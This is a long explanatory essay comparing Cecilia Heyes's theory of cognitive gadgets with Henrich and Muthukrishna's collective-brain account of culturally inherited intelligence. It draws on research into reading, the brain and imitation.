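# Cognitive gadgets and the collective brain as accounts of culturally inherited intelligence

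## Culturally inherited intelligence and the theories that explain it

People inherit genes from their parents, and languages, tools, techniques and habits of thought from a much wider group of people. Researchers in cultural evolution study how this cultural inheritance passes between people, how it changes over generations, and how much of human intelligence depends on it. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, argues that children learn even distinctively human ways of thinking from other people. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, and Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics argue that inventions come more from populations of people who learn from one another than from gifted individuals.

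Both theories try to explain why a person who had learned nothing from others would have little of normal human ability, despite having the same brain. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, Clarke and Heyes (2017) call a solitary and uneducated human a "fairly unimpressive specimen". Researchers cannot raise a child without culture to test this, so the evidence comes from people who lack part of this cultural inheritance.

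Homesigners are deaf people who have acquired neither a spoken nor a signed language and who communicate in gestures they invented. In Nicaragua, some reach adulthood this way in hearing families. They are sociable and at ease with strangers, but *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that watching other people did not teach them that someone can hold a false belief. *The counting principle makes number words unique* notes that unschooled homesigners also never learn to recite a count list, though they live in a numerate society and handle money. They can still keep track of one, two or three objects. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* notes that monkeys, fish and horses can do this too, but finds that learning a first language late harms even this ability in deaf children.

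Adults without local knowledge fare badly too. Marooned European explorers regularly starved where foragers had thrived for thousands of years, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 into the rainforest of Panama against the advice of the Cuna, who lived there. His men were experienced frontiersmen, but they could not make working fish-hooks or canoes, and they poisoned themselves with toxic plants and animals. Six died before a British survey team with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

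Neither case is a clean test, because homesigners lack a language rather than all culture and live among the artefacts of a literate society, while Strain's men had a culture, but one unsuited to the forest. The range of human habitats supports the same conclusion, though. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, quoted in Mesoudi and Thornton's *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (2018), observed that the same brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari, the Inuit on Arctic ice and the Ache in the forests of Paraguay.

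### Cumulative culture and cultural learning

Many animals learn from one another. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but the habit then stays the same. Mesoudi and Thornton count a culture as cumulative only if an individual or group changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats, bringing further improvements. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared the process to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction.

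Homing pigeons meet these conditions. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro, one bird learned a route over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a naive partner. The experimenters kept replacing the more experienced bird of each pair with a newcomer, over five generations, and the final routes were shorter than those of control birds that flew without newcomers. Still, a pigeon's route can only improve up to a fixed optimum. Human culture is more open-ended, because people chain techniques together, combine them and put them to new uses. Boyd and Richerson therefore set a stricter condition for cumulative culture in the full sense, which is that knowledge and skill must improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* uses the same condition.

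Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, a summary of her 2018 book, defines learning as the long-term storage of information from experience. Learning is social when contact with other agents assists it, and social learning is cultural when it also uses processes specialised for cultural inheritance, that is, for passing information on. Heyes's candidates for these processes are selective social learning (choosing when and from whom to learn), imitation, teaching, language and mindreading. Mindreading, also called theory of mind, means ascribing beliefs, desires and other mental states to people.

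Her definition leaves open whether genes or culture produced the specialisation. Henrich's book instead describes cultural learning as a sophisticated form of social learning in which individuals seek information from others. Clarke and Heyes object that weanling rats also do this when they seek out a feeding adult and eat the same food.

### Heyes: the mills as well as the grist

Few people dispute that culture gives us beliefs and techniques, which Heyes calls the grist. She claims that culture also supplies the mills, the mechanisms we think with. A cognitive gadget is a mental mechanism that a child builds through social interaction and that is shaped mainly by cultural evolution. The rival idea is the cognitive instinct, a mechanism whose specialised design people inherit mainly through genes. Heyes's model case of a gadget is reading, because writing is too recent for genetic evolution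 to have produced a mechanism specialised for reading.

Heyes gives a Darwinian explanation of why gadgets work well. Children develop slightly different mechanisms, some of which do their job better, and people pass these on through social interaction. A mechanism spreads when the people who have it pass it on to more learners, not just when they have more children. Parents, other adults and peers shape a child's mechanisms over years until they resemble those of the people around the child, so no mechanism is transferred whole. In a reply to critics, Heyes grants that deliberate design has mattered a good deal for technologies and ideas, but less for cognitive mechanisms such as mindreading, which on her account nobody set out to design.

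Heyes traces the information behind any mechanism to three sources: nature, which is information inherited genetically; nurture, which is information a developing person gets through direct interaction with the environment; and culture, which is information inherited through social interaction. She accepts that no trait has only one kind of cause, but asks where the features that make a mechanism effective came from.

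Her test compares what a mechanism can do with what a child could have learned from its surroundings. If the surroundings hold too little usable information to explain the mechanism, there is a "poverty of the stimulus", and genes must have supplied the rest. If they hold enough, there is a "wealth of the stimulus", and learning could have produced the mechanism. She then separates nurture from culture by looking at what an ability varies with. Variation with what a child can find out alone, or through forms of learning common among animals, suggests nurture, while variation with information available only through cultural learning suggests culture.

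Gaze-following illustrates the argument. Between two and four months, infants begin to look in the direction that moving eyes point, and later they do so more readily if the adult has first made eye contact. Some researchers attribute this to genetically inherited mindreading. Heyes replies that eye contact brings more social rewards than averted eyes do, and that a glance after eye contact more reliably points to an interesting object. Ordinary reinforcement learning could then produce the whole pattern from a simple inborn preference for faces.

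A wealth of the stimulus shows only that a child could have learned an ability, because an innate mechanism may also develop in a rich environment. How much information counts as usable also depends on how powerful a learner one assumes. Training studies, in which experimenters change a person's experience and see whether the ability changes, therefore provide stronger evidence than correlations between ability and upbringing.

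Heyes does not think that babies are blank slates. She proposes a genetic starter kit, a set of modest changes in temperament, attention, learning and executive control that let children acquire gadgets:

- **Temperament.** Humans tolerate one another better than their primate ancestors did and care more about social rewards, which gives children access to many teachers besides their mothers. Part of the evidence is that human skulls have become more feminine in shape over the last 200,000 years, which suggests weaker androgen activity and less aggression.
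- **Attention.** Newborns track a face-like triangle of dark blobs for longer than the same triangle upside down. They also suck harder to hear speech than to hear synthetic sounds of similar pitch.
- **Learning and control.** Compared with other apes, humans probably form associations faster and learn more of them in parallel. They also have more working memory, inhibition and mental flexibility, and a disproportionately large prefrontal cortex.

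This evidence is uneven because the newborn experiments measure a preference directly, while any conclusion about temperament from the skulls depends on a series of inferences about hormones. The theory also depends on the kit being general. *The cultural evolution of teaching* states that the changes that help a child learn to teach also help with foraging, tool use and language.

### Henrich and Muthukrishna: the collective brain

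Henrich and Muthukrishna start from the fact that the brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size over a few million years, although brain tissue uses a lot of energy and large heads make birth harder. Their cultural brain hypothesis is that brains grew because they allowed animals to acquire, store and manage useful knowledge, whether learned alone or from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, model this on three assumptions: larger brains have greater biological drawbacks, larger brains hold more adaptive knowledge, and such knowledge helps an animal survive or reproduce.

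Their simulation begins with 50 groups of ten individuals, each with a brain of size *b* and an amount of knowledge *a*, where 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *b*. At the start, *b* is 1, *a* is 0, and in the main runs nobody learns from anyone else. Individuals then learn, sometimes migrate, and survive or die depending on their brain size and knowledge, while the tendency to learn from others evolves. Under a narrow set of conditions, knowledge lets individuals support larger brains, which in turn let them learn more from others. This feedback requires accurate transmission, well-connected groups, and ancestors clever enough to have discovered something worth copying. It is also more likely when reproduction is not concentrated among a few individuals.

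The simulation reproduces correlations that biologists had already observed across species, such as the one between brain size and group size. This counts in its favour but is not decisive, because that correlation is also predicted by the social brain hypothesis, which holds that brains grew to handle the complications of group life.

People whose brains evolved to absorb culture need not be especially inventive as individuals. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) attribute invention to the collective brain, a population of people who learn from one another, viewed as a single system that produces and keeps innovations. They trace innovations to serendipity, recombination and incremental improvement.

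Serendipity is a lucky accident. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, but he recognised what he had found because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems. Recombination joins separate ideas, which would explain why several people so often make the same discovery at about the same time. For example, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and travelled among islands before each arrived at the idea of natural selection. Incremental improvement slowly refines what already exists. At least 22 people had built incandescent lightbulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

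One can collect anecdotes like these for almost any theory of invention, and Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that nobody has examined a random sample of innovations. Mesoudi and Thornton cite better evidence for recombination, an analysis of patents by Youn and colleagues. The share of patents that combined two or more earlier ones had risen since 1870 and far exceeded the share that did not. Patents leave out a lot of human invention, but they include a record of the earlier inventions they build on.

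How fast a collective brain innovates depends on sociality, transmission fidelity and variance. Sociality covers both the number of learners and the links between them. With more people to learn from, a learner is more likely to find a highly skilled one, a relation Henrich expressed as an equation in 2004. Transmission fidelity is how closely a learner's skill matches that of the person copied. Patient teachers, long childhoods and writing all raise it. Variance is the spread of results when people copy. Most copying errors are harmful, but a wide spread also produces occasional improvements, which others can choose to copy.

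Patents per person in American counties doubled in the two decades after a railway arrived, according to work cited in *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023). This suggests that connecting people increases innovation, but railways also bring customers and capital, so the figure cannot isolate the effect of the flow of ideas. More connection is not always better, since a tightly linked population may settle too early on one solution. Electric cars made up over a third of American production in 1900, but nearly disappeared for a century after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range.

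### Where the theories part

Henrich and Muthukrishna agree with Heyes that culture changes how people think. They describe numeracy and literacy as upgrades to the mind, and cite her book. They disagree with her about where the mechanisms of cultural learning come from. Henrich's book, as Clarke and Heyes quote it, attributes culture to "genetically evolved psychological adaptations for learning from other people". On this view, natural selection on genes built these adaptations, though experience may tune them. Heyes thinks these mechanisms are largely products of culture. Stanford (2019), in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, describes Henrich's side as the common assumption in the field, that innate abilities came first and culture built on them.

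People tend to learn from the old, the successful and the majority, and Henrich regards these biases as genetic adaptations for acquiring culture. Heyes points out that other animals show similar biases, and that ordinary attention can explain most of them, because people and animals learn more from whichever model they watch most. She counts only explicit rules, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet, as cultural learning. She thinks people learn these rules from each other, and some cross-cultural evidence supports this. Fijians, for example, are less inclined than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. Such variation fits her account well, though a genetically inherited bias tuned by experience could produce some of it.

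Clarke and Heyes also ask why cultural evolution could not produce ways of learning if it can produce complex tools and institutions without a designer. One possible answer is genetic assimilation, in which traits that individuals once had to learn gradually come under genetic control. But culture can also remove the pressure for genetic change. Cheese and yoghurt gave people much of the nourishment in milk with less of its lactose, which slowed selection for the ability to digest lactose.

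Henrich thinks human populations share much the same mental equipment for learning from others and differ mainly in their size, connectedness and accumulated knowledge. Heyes thinks the equipment itself can also improve within historical time, and can decay if the social practices that build it lapse.

### Three meanings of "intelligence from culture"

The claim that intelligence comes from culture can mean three things, which can all be illustrated with numbers. *Externalized intelligence* is problem-solving ability that depends on tools, records and institutions outside the brain, such as written numerals and account books. *Installed mechanisms* are ways of thinking that culture has built inside a person's head, such as a counting routine, which still works without the account book. *Population search* is the process by which many people, over generations, find and keep solutions that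 none of them could have found alone. Hindu-Arabic numerals came about this way, developing largely in India and reaching Europe through Persia and the Islamic world.

People can have one of these without another, so evidence for one meaning is not necessarily evidence for the others. Nicaraguan homesigners have coins and notes but no counting routine. Strain's men had language and the usual mental abilities, but they lacked what the Cuna and their ancestors had discovered in that forest.

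The distinction is relevant to the dispute over whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability that would follow once AI can design better AI. Sceptics such as the AI researcher François Chollet object that intelligence belongs to civilization more than to individual brains, so a smarter machine could not start such a rise by itself.

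## How learning to read changes the brain

Reading is Heyes's model case of a gadget because writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old. At most four civilizations invented writing independently. Morin (2019) notes in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?* that most societies in history were illiterate until they came into contact with a literate one. More than four in five people can now read.

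Even researchers who disagree about most other human abilities agree that people inherit reading through culture. Scott-Phillips (2022), in *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?*, finds no compelling evidence that natural selection gave people special adaptations for passing on culture, but thinks it adapted them for social life and communication. He too counts literacy among the clearest examples of a skill that looks designed for its purpose and would not exist without cultural support.

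### From script to speech and meaning

A fluent reader first identifies letters and their order, whatever their size, font or case. According to the dual-route cascade model that Max Coltheart and colleagues published in 2001, the reader can then arrive at a pronunciation in two ways. One is to convert letters into sounds by rule, which works for regular words such as "mint" and invented ones such as "blick". The other is to recognise the whole word and retrieve its stored pronunciation, which English readers need to do for irregular words such as "yacht". Recognising a word also gives access to its meaning. A beginner who sounds out an unfamiliar spelling can reach the meaning through the spoken word instead.

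Heyes uses this model to illustrate the kind of differences between people's reading mechanisms that cultural selection acts on. For example, a mechanism that can pronounce only regular words differs from one that can also pronounce irregular words.

Much of letter recognition takes place in the visual word form area, a patch of cortex on the underside of the left hemisphere, where the occipital and temporal lobes meet. It responds to strings of letters in a script the person has learned, and it lies in much the same place in readers of different languages and scripts. Ventura (2014), in *Let's face it*, attributes this consistency to properties the tissue has before a person learns to read. The tissue favours input from the centre of gaze, lies on a pathway that can recognise a shape despite changes in appearance, and has fairly direct connections to language areas.

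The surrounding region's response to print grows with practice. *Learning and retrieving holistic and componential visual-verbal associations* reports a four-year study of one group of children. The region responded more to written words as the children's reading improved, and this response correlated with how accurately they named familiar words but not with how well they read invented ones. This suggests that the region contributes more to recognising whole words than to converting letters to sounds by rule, although the visual word form area itself also responds to invented words.

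### Comparing readers with people who never learned

Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. Ten could not read, 22 had not gone to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school in childhood. Most earlier studies compared only schooled and unschooled people, so they could not separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. Eleven of the schooled readers had social and economic backgrounds similar to those of the illiterate group.

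Spoken instructions produced similar brain activity in every group, so the illiterate participants were not simply paying less attention. In good readers, the relevant areas responded as strongly to written instructions as to spoken ones, but in illiterate participants they showed no response to the written instructions. Reading skill accounted for almost half of the variation between people in how strongly the visual word form area responded to letter strings. In readers, written sentences also activated nearly all of the left-hemisphere network that processes spoken language.

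The brains of literate and illiterate people also responded differently to things other than text. Primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, responded more strongly in literate people to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, which fits the horizontal layout of Roman script. The planum temporale, a region involved in processing speech sounds, responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in literate people as in illiterate people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such effects probably arise because a sound varies with the speaker and the word, while its written symbol stays the same and so helps the reader group the variants together.

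In another task, participants heard a string of sounds and decided whether it was a real word. The visual word form area became active in readers but not in illiterate participants. There was no text, so readers were apparently drawing on their knowledge of spelling. This is good evidence that literacy installs a mechanism in the brain as well as giving people access to external records.

Almost all of these differences also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults. Their visual word form area responded much more strongly to text than that of illiterate participants, and only slightly less strongly than that of the most proficient readers. However, the Brazilian late learners needed a wider network to read, which spanned both hemispheres and included parietal areas associated with slow, effortful reading.

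### Teaching people to read

People who learn to read as adults may already differ from those who do not. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by following the same people as they learn.

*A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* describes how Braga and colleagues tracked one illiterate adult learning to read. At first the visual word form area responded equally to words, faces and checkerboards. Its response to words then rose steadily as the learner's reading improved.

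In larger studies, researchers have taught functionally illiterate adults, who went to school but still read poorly. *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults* compared 20 adults who took an intensive course with ten who took a conventional one. The researchers measured the N170, an electrical brain response that peaks about 170 milliseconds after an image appears. The response to words grew only in the intensive group, whose reading and writing also improved. All these adults already responded more to words than to strings of symbols, so the experiment shows an existing mechanism improving rather than a new one forming.

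Literacy training also changes how brain areas work together. *Changed functional connectivity at rest in functional illiterates after extensive literacy training* compared 20 functionally illiterate German adults with 20 ordinary readers. Before training, activity in a network of visual areas was less closely coordinated in the poor readers, but it became more coordinated afterwards. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, found that learning to read also changes connections between the cortex and deeper brain structures.

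Random assignment gives the best evidence about causes. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned children aged about five to 30 hours of lessons over two weeks in either letters or spoken language. Before and after the lessons, they measured the children's brain responses to words, faces and cars using magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces.

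Only the children who had studied letters got better at naming letters and sounding out invented words. The two courses also had different effects on how the future site of the visual word form area responded to words relative to cars, mainly because the response to words fell in the spoken-language group. It rose only slightly in the letters group, by an amount that chance could explain, and neither course produced a clearly word-selective region. In an earlier study, brief training with a tablet game did produce word-selective responses in preschool children. This trial shows that two weeks of teaching can alter visual cortex, but not that they can build the mature reading mechanism.

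### Neuronal recycling and face recognition

If people have no genes for a reading area, the visual word form area must develop in cortex that evolved to do something else. In what Stanislas Dehaene calls neuronal recycling, a new cultural skill takes over circuits that evolved for a similar task, in this case recognizing objects and faces. The circuits' existing properties limit where in the brain the skill can develop. In its original form, the hypothesis also predicts that the new skill competes with the older function and weakens it.

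In their 2010 study, Dehaene and colleagues found some competition between reading and face recognition for space in the cortex. At the site of the visual word form area, illiterate adults responded more strongly to faces than literate adults of similar background did. But the places most responsive to faces were just as active in good readers as in poor ones. Good readers' responses to faces were weaker only in the surrounding cortex, some distance from those places, as though reading had kept the face areas from spreading. This reduction was clearest in people who had learned to read as children, when the visual cortex is more malleable.

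Later work casts doubt on the idea that reading takes over brain area used for faces. In *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction*, Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues (2019) scanned a larger group of adults, from completely illiterate to highly literate. According to *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, a summary of the study by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, reading did not shrink or shift the areas for faces, houses or tools. Letters and faces produced more similar patterns of activity in readers than in non-readers, which suggests that the word area overlaps with its neighbours instead of displacing them.

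*Does Neuronal Recycling Result in Destructive Competition?* tested whether learning to read makes people worse at recognising things, which brain activity alone cannot show. The study included 97 people from the same socioeconomic background whose reading ranged from none to fluent. Better readers were also better at recognising objects, even after the researchers adjusted for cognitive ability and familiarity with tests. This is a correlation, but it is the opposite of what harmful competition predicts.

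Studies of children give mixed evidence on whether words take over cortex that already responded to something else. In the trial by Yeatman and colleagues, children in the letters group whose response to words grew most also tended to show a growing response to faces, which should have shrunk if words and faces were competing for cortex. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times before and during their first year of school. Yeatman and colleagues cite this among recent work suggesting that the word area forms in cortex with no strong earlier preference. But they also cite a longer study in which, over the elementary school years, some cortex that had responded to limbs came to respond to words.

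Some researchers have proposed that the right hemisphere dominates face recognition because learning to read displaces face processing from the left. Rossion and Lochy (2021), in *Is human face recognition lateralized to the right*, object that infants' brains already respond more strongly to faces in the right hemisphere at a few months of age. They also find no consistent evidence that literacy affects how well people recognise faces.

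The evidence best supports a mild form of recycling. Reading depends on visual cortex that was already suited to it, and may take over some areas that would otherwise have come to respond to other categories, but it has not been shown to impair face recognition. Reading more plausibly conflicts with how the visual system handles mirror images. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* explains that the visual system initially treats a shape and its mirror image as the same thing. This helps people recognise most objects, but readers must override it to tell *b* from *d*.

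### From reading to older abilities

Heyes uses reading to test arguments for cognitive instincts. Some researchers consider mindreading an instinct because it relies on specialised brain areas and because autism, which can impair it, is partly heritable. But reading relies on brain areas that are about as specialised, and dyslexia is also partly heritable. If this kind of evidence proved that an ability was an instinct, reading would be one too.

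Genes can influence a learned skill through the more general abilities it depends on. For instance, a gene that made speech sounds harder to tell apart could make reading difficult without being a gene for reading. Brain differences can also result from difficulty with reading rather than cause it. Children with dyslexia have weaker responses in the planum temporale, which some researchers took to be a cause of dyslexia. Dehaene and colleagues point out that it could equally be a consequence, since learning to read strengthens that response.

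This argument refutes two popular reasons for calling mindreading an instinct, but it does not show that mindreading is a gadget. Nichols, Moll and Mackey (2019), in *Rethinking Cultural Evolutionary Psychology*, reconstruct a stronger argument from Heyes's book. Reading print and reading minds both derive meaning from signs, develop slowly and vary between cultures. According to the argument, since people learn to read print from teachers, they must also learn to read minds from others. That conclusion does not follow, because abilities with different origins can share all these features. Heyes needs direct evidence about how mindreading develops, and she offers some.

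Scott-Phillips suggests that to support a claim of biological adaptation, researchers should be able to specify the computation and connect it to a recurrent problem that mattered for survival or reproduction. They should also show that it emerges at an appropriate age, in a predictable way and in much the same form across cultures. Reading does not meet the cross-cultural criterion, because nobody develops it in a society without writing.

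In *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, Buskell (2020) raises a different difficulty: how could cultural input (grist) build the mental mechanisms that process it (mills)? He answers with the example of the mental abacus. Students first learn to calculate by moving beads on a real abacus, and after long practice they can do it by imagining one. Priyanshi Somani, who won the Mental Calculation World Cup in 2010, could add ten ten-digit numbers this way in seconds. The arrangement of the beads has shaped how such people calculate. Reading suggests the same answer, since print is an input to the visual system and practice with it changes how that system responds. Heyes accepts abacus calculation as a gadget, although she is more interested in abilities that nearly everyone has.

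### Teaching and invention

Morin thinks reading is a poor model for imitation, language and mindreading. Conversation about mental states may help children pass tests of mindreading, but literacy never appears without training and often fails to develop even with a lot of it. He also does not think that mindreading is shown to be cultural by differences between societies in when children acquire it. The age of puberty also varies between societies, partly for social reasons, and nobody concludes that puberty is as cultural as reading.

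Heyes thinks that children can acquire gadgets without formal lessons, through conversation, storytelling, taking turns and moving in time with others, and that frequent repetition makes up for the imprecision of each episode. This weakens the objection that mindreading is not taught in schools. It also makes the theory harder to test, because almost every child gets some of this experience, whereas many people have grown up without writing.

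Morin also doubts that blind cultural selection produces gadgets, because a few people typically create a writing system by giving existing symbols phonetic values. Heyes agrees that deliberate design contributes to literacy, but she thinks it doesn't contribute to most other gadgets. She argues by elimination for cultural selection. She holds that a mechanism that works well must owe this to intelligent design, genetic selection or cultural selection, and she thinks the evidence from cognitive science counts against genetic selection.

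This argument is no stronger than her case against genetic selection. Morin's example is also less damaging than it first appears, because the scribes who invented scripts chose the signs but did not plan the visual word form area, the mechanism used to read them.

### How gadgets could spread

Heyes proposes that gadgets spread through cultural group selection, in which groups with a useful cultural trait do better than groups without it. She imagines a population divided into two social groups that do not differ genetically. Everyone can imitate, but some people have a version of the mechanism with a richer set of learned links between seeing whole-body movements and performing them, so they are better at copying how others dance, stalk prey and throw spears.

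M′ is more common in Y. People with M′ cooperate better and are better at passing on techniques for hunting and fighting, so Y has an advantage. In one form of cultural group selection, groups where M′ is common gain more new members. In the other, they produce more descendant groups, as might happen when a large band splits and its offshoots keep its practices. Either way, M′ becomes more common without any genetic change.

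Morin objects that literacy did not spread like this. The Egyptian, Sumerian and Maya states that invented writing are gone. China also invented writing, but most readers today do not speak Chinese. An alphabet that began in Egypt spread to peoples who had no political or linguistic ties with the pharaohs, and it kept spreading after Egypt fell. Until recently only a small minority of people could read, so whole societies did not become literate together.

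Defenders of cultural group selection could answer that groups were more separate in prehistory. Morin doubts this, because people have long married outside their own groups, which brings different languages and customs together. Defenders could also count one group's copying of another as group selection, but Morin thinks the theory would then lose its distinctive claim that culture changes because some groups grow and others disappear. In her reply to commentators, Heyes concedes that she says relatively little about these dynamics in her book, and invites others to model them.

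Birch and Heyes (2020) offer a broader account in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution* that fits literacy better. They distinguish slow cultural selection, in which people with a useful skill have more children and teach it to them, from fast cultural selection, in which they attract more learners. Both kinds can operate on individuals or on groups. A scribe with many pupils can therefore spread literacy without having children and without any group replacing another.

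Their main idea is culture-culture coevolution. A culturally inherited mechanism evolves in response to a cultural environment and changes that environment, which allows the mechanism to evolve further without any genetic change. In gene-culture coevolution, the population's genes also change, as when dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk.

Birch and Heyes use this idea to explain how cumulative culture could have begun. Early human ancestors, like many animals, could learn from those around them. Longer childhoods let them learn more from their parents, and families with better techniques had more surviving children. Something similar may be happening among dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, where daughters learn from their mothers to protect their beaks with sponges while foraging on the sea floor. Mothers who forage this way have more offspring than other mothers.

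In the next step, children learned whom to watch by following their parents' attention. This stopped working well in larger groups, where a child might notice that elders knew useful things but not which elder knew most. Perhaps 700,000 years ago, people began to use explicit rules, such as learning to make stone tools from whoever made the most symmetrical ones. Skilled people could then attract learners from outside their families, so improvements could spread within a generation. On this account, faster cultural selection produced imitation, mindreading and other gadgets specialised for cultural learning.

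The account shows how gadgets could have evolved without genes for each of them, given a starter kit of more general genetic changes, but it does not show that they did. The dates are conjectures based on stone tools and estimated group sizes, and fossils cannot show whether a child followed an explicit rule.

### Could gadgets have become instincts?

The comparison with reading is also difficult because writing is so recent. It has existed for about 6,000 years, or 240 generations of 25 years. Heyes tentatively suggests that distinctively human mechanisms began to evolve culturally about 250,000 years ago, or 10,000 generations ago. Over that time, selection could have favoured mutations that let imitation or mindreading develop with less experience, until the ability became an instinct rather than a gadget. This process is called genetic assimilation.

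Nichols and colleagues were surprised to find genetic assimilation in Heyes's book, and read her as saying that it does turn gadgets into instincts. Her later summary presents it only as a possibility. She argues that if assimilation had occurred, people should learn an ability faster under natural conditions than under unnatural ones, and she has looked for evidence of this and found none. Birch and Heyes leave assimilation out of their account because they think present-day evidence suggests that children still inherit these mechanisms culturally.

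Heyes also suggests that gadgets might resist genetic assimilation because genes change too slowly. Imitation has to keep up with new gestures, rituals and manual skills, and rules about whom to copy have to keep up with changes in who knows what. But this is a better argument against genes fixing the content of an ability than against genes fixing part of the mechanism. Children could inherit a readiness to look for mental states, for example, and still learn from others which states to look for. Heyes allows for such mixtures. She treats gadgets and instincts as the two ends of a continuum, and thinks a claim about where a mechanism lies on it needs specific evidence about how that mechanism develops.

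## Whether imitation is learned

Imitation is a harder case for Heyes than reading, because children don't need lessons to imitate, and from the late 1970s many psychologists believed that babies could do it from birth. It is also her most fully explained example of how social interaction could build a mental mechanism.

In everyday speech, imitation means almost any kind of copying, but most researchers now use the word only when watching someone causes an observer to move parts of the body in the same way. In *Imitation*, Heyes (2024) gives the example of a girl who watches her father pick up a block with his whole hand. If she then picks one up with her fingertips, she has probably not imitated him. Researchers call it emulation when an observer reproduces only the effect on an object.

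To test for imitation, the father could use his whole hand on some trials and his fingertips on others. The girl is imitating if she uses each grip more often after seeing it than after seeing the other. This cross-target procedure rules out the possibility that watching her father merely made her more interested in blocks.

### The correspondence problem

A child who wants to copy a hand sign can look at its own hand, compare it with the adult's and adjust. This does not work for a frown, because the child sees the adult's face but not its own. It must turn the sight of a frown into the muscle movements that produce one, even though a frown looks nothing like it feels. Psychologists call this the correspondence problem. Whole-body movements such as bowing raise the same problem, because a bow looks different to the person making it. Speech sounds are easier to copy, since speakers can hear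 themselves. Emulation is also easier, since an observer can see whether the object has ended up in the right place.

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants learn to copy facial gestures through interaction with the world, at about 8 to 12 months. Meltzoff and Moore (1977), in *Imitation of Facial and Manual Gestures by Human Neonates*, reported that babies of 12 to 21 days could already do it. To explain this, Meltzoff and Moore (1997) proposed a model called active intermodal mapping, in which babies are born able to represent other people's movements and their own in a common code. The code describes how parts of the body are arranged, whether the baby sees the arrangement or feels it. The baby compares what it feels with what it has seen, and corrects its attempts until the two match. In this model, babies learn which muscle movements produce which positions through "body babbling",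 their own spontaneous movements, but the match between self and other is inborn.

Heyes objects that the model posits a device without explaining how it works. It does not specify how the brain gets from the image of a face to the common code. Some researchers have identified the device with mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees a similar one. In Heyes's view this leaves the problem unsolved, because it does not explain how such a cell matches the sight of an open mouth to opening one's own mouth rather than one's eyes.

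### Associative sequence learning

In Heyes's own theory, associative sequence learning, imitation requires only that seeing an action and doing it have often happened together. The imitator does not have to recognise that the two actions are alike.

When a baby closes its hand, a motor representation of the movement is active in its brain. If the baby is watching its hand, a visual representation of a closing hand is active at the same time. Each time this happens, the link between the two representations gets stronger, through the same kind of learning that taught Pavlov's dogs to connect a signal with food. The link works in both directions, so when the baby later sees someone else's hand close, the visual representation activates the motor one, and the baby can copy the movement.

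Children cannot see their own faces directly, but they can get such pairings for facial expressions in other ways. A mirror lets a child see its face while feeling it move. Adults also imitate babies: when a baby raises its eyebrows and its mother raises hers in reply, the baby sees her movement while feeling its own. In dances, drills and clapping games, many people make the same movement at once, so each person sees others doing roughly what he or she is doing.

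These links let a child copy single movements it has already made. To explain how people copy new actions, Heyes adds two general abilities. Perceptual sequence learning records the order of events a person observes. Motor sequence learning stores the order of a person's own movements and normally requires practice, as in learning to ride a bicycle. The links connect the two abilities. When someone watches an unfamiliar dance made up of familiar movements, seeing each movement activates its motor counterpart in turn, so the watcher can begin to learn the sequence without having performed it.

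According to the theory, people can copy only actions whose components they have already linked. A link allows imitation but does not compel it, which is why people do not copy everything they see.

Every kind of animal that researchers have tested can learn associations, so the theory must explain why humans imitate so much better than other species. Heyes attributes the difference mainly to humans' surroundings. Human children grow up with mirrors, games, rituals and adults who copy them, which give them far more of the necessary pairings than other animals get.

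### Training experiments

If links form because events occur together, not because they look alike, new pairings should change what people imitate. Heyes describes several experiments that test this.

Adults do not usually imitate robots. Press and colleagues briefly trained people by having them make a movement while a robot made a similar one. Afterwards, the participants imitated robots as much as they imitated other people.

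Another experiment trained people to do the opposite of imitating, by moving their little finger whenever they saw an index finger move. Normally, watching someone's index finger move slightly activates the muscles of the watcher's own index finger. The training reversed this automatic response, so that the same sight activated the muscles of the little finger more than those of the index finger.

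A third group of experiments tested what people learn by watching someone press keys in a complex order. Participants could reproduce the sequence when their fingers were in the same positions as the demonstrator's. They failed when their hands were crossed, so that the right hand worked the left-hand keys, and when they had to use their thumbs. Since the keys and their order were the same in every version, the participants had apparently learned finger movements and not just a list of keys.

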